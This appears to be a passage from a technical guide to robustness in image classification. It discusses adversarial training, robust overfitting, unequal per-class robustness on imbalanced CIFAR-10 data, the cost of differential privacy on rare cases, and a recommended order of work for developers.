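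These examples need not all have labels. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar model with $d$ input values and proves that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt d$ can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. The classifier first labels the new examples itself and then learns from them. The proof covers only this artificial kind of data, but it is consistent with the large gains in robust accuracy that researchers have obtained by adding generated images.

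*Robust Alignment* also suggests a way to lose less accuracy without new data. The researchers identified CIFAR-10 training images that an attack of 0.8/255 could push across a class boundary. Using much smaller changes than the usual 8/255 on these images during training had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and well-chosen changes improved clean accuracy. Using smaller changes on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Developers can also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which does this, came closest to the best ordinary model in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 comparison, 4.3 points behind.

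### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network can usually fit its whole training set with little harm to its average accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that during adversarial training, errors on attacked test images fall at first and then rise, while errors on attacked training images keep falling. This is called robust overfitting. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Rice and colleagues proposed early stopping as the remedy.

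To stop at the right time, the developer has to attack a validation set at regular intervals during training and keep the weights with the highest robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is a poor guide because it can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. The validation images must also be separate from the final test images.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the network giving up features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and lorries from animals, but they also raise the score for "lorry" on a picture of a car, and training with ordinary labels penalises any score for the wrong class. Late in training, the network can reduce its loss further by discarding such features. In one CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. The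 overlap between the features used for different classes grew until then and had shrunk considerably by the end.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) instead attribute robust overfitting to training images that a given network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 copies of each of four network designs, using six methods, and recorded which images every copy of a design misclassified under attack, even at its best epoch. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images out of 50,000. If training continues, the network fits these images by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network. They also found that robust overfitting became more severe when they replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones.

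Both explanations imply that softer labels, such as "80% car, 20% lorry" instead of "car", should help. A second network, the teacher, can supply them. Soft labels penalise shared features less, and a teacher that assigns low confidence to an unlearnable image does not train the student to memorise it. Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five training methods. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, and finished at 40.7% under AutoAttack. Those of the uncertain teacher lost only 0.5 points and finished at 50.6%.

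The two teachers differed in other ways, but the same pattern appeared across a larger group of public models. More robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. The experiment with replaced images tests Lee and Chung's explanation more directly than the success of soft labels, which does not show which explanation is right. Their remedy may reduce accuracy on rare cases, because the uncertain teacher's students learned to ignore some difficult training images, and these could include the only examples of a rare case.

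### Unequal protection

Adversarial training can leave large differences in accuracy between classes even when every class has the same number of training images. Zhi and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 71.9% of attacked ship images in CIFAR-10 but only 21.2% of attacked cat images. Cats resemble dogs and other animals in the dataset more than ships resemble any other class, so a small change to an image is more likely to move a cat into another class.

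Robust accuracy averaged over all classes is a poor measure of safety if an attacker can choose what to submit. An attacker who only needs the network to make some mistake can submit images of cats and succeed 79% of the time, compared with 28% for ships. If the attacker needs a particular object misread, such as a stop sign, the relevant figure is the robust accuracy on that class. How common the class was in the training data does not matter in either case.

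Imbalanced data make the differences larger. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, even proved that adversarial training can make a rare class less robust than ordinary training does. The reason is that an attack weakens the evidence in the image, so the best guess depends more on how common each class is. In one of their examples, one class is five times as common as the other, and each input has two values that average +1 or −1 with noise of standard deviation 1. The attacker can change each value by 0.5. Their formulas give the following accuracies under attack:

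| Training | Common class | Rare class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Adversarial | 97% | 33% | 86% |

Cho and colleagues found the same reversal on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, but tested it only with a weak attack of 2/255. Stronger attacks usually defeat an ordinary network on every class.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, proposed RobustLT, which uses larger changes to attack rare classes during training. This pushes the boundary further from the rare examples, much as LDAM does with its margins. For class $y$, the limit is

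$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{j}P(j)\sqrt{\ln K_j}}$$

where $K_y$ is the number of images in the most common class divided by the number in class $y$, $P(j)$ is the share of class $j$ in the data, and $\alpha$ is a setting. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the most common class had 50 times as many images as the rarest and $\alpha$ was 0.3. The formula then gives limits of 5.6/255 for the most common class and about 12.9/255 for the rarest, with an average of 8/255 over the training images. RobustLT also starts with tiny changes and increases them over much of the training.

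The table shows results on two other versions of CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack of size 8/255. "Tail" means the eight rarest of the ten classes.

| Largest class ÷ smallest | Training | Clean, all | Clean, tail | Robust, all | Robust, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adversarial training | 74.3% | 68.9% | 35.1% | 24.5% |
| 10 | The same with RobustLT | 78.1% | 73.5% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| 100 | Adversarial training | 51.0% | 40.5% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
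| 100 | The same with RobustLT | 53.1% | 42.1% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
| 100 | With balanced softmax and more augmentation | 75.1% | 70.6% | 34.9% | 26.4% |
| 100 | The same with RobustLT | 73.5% | 68.9% | 39.3% | 32.3% |

With an imbalance ratio of 100, plain adversarial training classifies 10.9% of attacked tail images correctly. Its overall accuracy on attacked images is 25.2%, which implies about 82% for the two most common classes. Balanced softmax and augmentation helped the tail more than RobustLT alone did. Adding RobustLT to them improved robustness further but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

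In *TAET*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting balanced robustness, the average of the robust accuracies on each class. Their method switches from ordinary to adversarial training partway through, using a loss that gives more weight to the classes on which the network is currently performing worst. On CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10, it achieved a balanced robustness of 30.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.3% for balanced softmax. Robust accuracy under PGD on trucks, the rarest class, rose from 19% to 27%, but judging by the figures, the test probably had only 100 trucks, so this difference could be due to chance. On a real long-tailed collection of skin images, balanced robustness improved by only 0.7 percentage points.

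### The cost of limiting memorisation

Some developers limit memorisation on purpose, to protect private data or to reduce the influence of wrong labels. Differential privacy, the property behind the reusable holdout, sets a strict limit. In its simplest form, adding one example to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^c$, where a smaller $c$ means more privacy. For a training example $(x_i,y_i)$, this gives

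$$P_{f\leftarrow S}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]\;\le\;e^{c}\,P_{f\leftarrow S\setminus i}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

In the earlier example, 30% of networks classified the photograph of a recumbent bicycle correctly without training on it, and 98% did after training on it. With $c=0.1$, the second figure could not exceed 33%. If a network needs to memorise that photograph to recognise similar bicycles, a network trained under this limit will miss those too.

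The limit loosens as the number of examples grows, because $k$ examples of one kind can multiply the probability by up to $e^{kc}$. The probability of a wrong answer can likewise shrink by at most that factor. With $c=0.1$, ten independent photographs of recumbent bicycles would allow up to 74% accuracy, and thirty would allow up to 97%. A single photograph with $c=1$ would also allow up to 74%. A real network may do worse.

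The usual way to train a network with differential privacy is to cap the influence of each example on every training step and then add random noise. If 100 photographs of ordinary cyclists push the weights in the same direction, their effects add up and outweigh the noise. A single photograph of a recumbent bicycle has at most a hundredth of their combined effect, and the noise can hide it. Private training can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly on average but a lot on rare cases.

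When Feldman and Zhang removed memorised training images, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from the few test images that depended on them. In Waterbirds, strong weight decay with the ordinary loss also reduced accuracy on the worst group far more than average accuracy.

Shrinking a network to save computation can make it worse at handling unusual examples. Lee and Chung found 1,559 training images that their largest network never learned to classify robustly, and 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. They compared different designs instead of compressing one network, and they did not check how many of these images showed rare cases. Still, a developer who compresses a model should test it again on each subgroup, even if its overall accuracy has hardly changed.

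A developer can limit the damage by collecting more examples of the rare kinds before restricting memorisation. If the aim is only to remove the effect of wrong labels, finding and correcting those labels is safer than suppressing memorisation everywhere. Where strong weight decay is necessary, group DRO can protect the rare groups, as it did on Waterbirds.

### Overfitting the examples that rebalancing emphasises

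Rebalancing can make a network memorise its few rare images, and Cho and colleagues found that this happens under adversarial training. They used a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest, and measured robust accuracy under PGD at the best point in training and at the end. RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL are earlier methods that combine adversarial training with rebalancing.

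| Method | All classes, best → end | Tail class, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 29.3% → 27.0% | 1.0% → 2.2% |
| RoBal | 35.3% → 28.0% | 33.1% → 15.9% |
| REAT | 36.0% → 28.7% | 29.1% → 11.6% |
| AT-BSL | 35.9% → 29.4% | 22.0% → 8.7% |
| Cho and colleagues | 38.9% → 37.8% | 36.9% → 36.2% |

All three earlier methods made the tail class far more robust at first, but it lost more than half of that robustness by the end of training. Overall robust accuracy fell by only 6 to 7 points, so a developer watching only that figure would have missed most of the loss. In *TAET*, AT-BSL's robustness likewise peaked around epoch 25 of 100, then declined as clean accuracy rose.

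Cho and colleagues first train a teacher on a balanced selection of the data, which repeats rare images and leaves out some common ones. They then train the main network on all the data, using balanced softmax and the teacher's soft labels. The teacher sees the same few rare images many times, but training it for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the main network, may limit how much it memorises. For other rebalancing methods, early stopping is the simplest protection, as long as the developer chooses the stopping point using both rare-class and average accuracy.

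### An order of work

The table shows how each remedy usually affects the three failures. The effects depend on the data and the settings, so the entries are starting assumptions to test.

| Remedy | Overfitting | Rare cases | Adversarial vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied real data | Reduces it, except when the model can only just fit its data | Helps if the new data include them | Helps mostly when combined with adversarial training |
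| Correcting wrong labels | Reduces it | Helps, unless a program deletes unusual examples as mistakes | Can reduce it |
| Stronger weight decay | Reduces it | Can hurt them unless training also protects rare groups | Little protection by itself |
| Early stopping | Reduces it | Can help or hurt, depending on which accuracy decides when to stop | Preserves the gains of adversarial training |
| Differentially private training | Reduces it | Often hurts them | No protection by itself against altered inputs |
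| Rebalancing | Can make the network overfit rare examples | Helps, often at some cost to common classes | Spreads the protection of adversarial training more evenly |
| Adversarial training | Adds robust overfitting | Can leave them with little protection | Reduces it for the attacks used in training |

The developer should first secure a clean test set by removing near-duplicates and leaked items, checking doubtful labels and keeping some data aside for a final score, because every later decision depends on it. If test items have leaked into the training data, a remedy that reduces memorisation will seem to do harm, because it also removes the part of the score that came from memorising those items.

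The next step is to measure the model's performance on each subgroup. Doing this before any hardening gives the developer a baseline and shows where more data would help. Collecting that data early also helps with hardening, because adversarial training needs many examples and performs poorly on rare classes.

Hardening against attack comes last because it takes the most computation and can undo the earlier repairs. The developer should first decide whether a realistic attacker exists, since hardening a model that nobody is likely to attack may not be worth losing several points of clean accuracy. If hardening is worthwhile, the developer should measure robust accuracy separately for each class and important subgroup.

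After every change, the developer should repeat all three measurements: the score on fresh data, the accuracy on each subgroup and the accuracy under attack. These checks should use validation data, with the final test set kept for the end, because choosing between versions by their scores can overfit the data used to score them. The risk is greatest for small subgroups. For ten versions fixed in advance, the formula for test-set reuse allows an error of 1.7 points on 10,000 images, but 24 points on the 50 images of cyclists at night. A developer who plans to compare many versions should therefore collect more of those images before starting.
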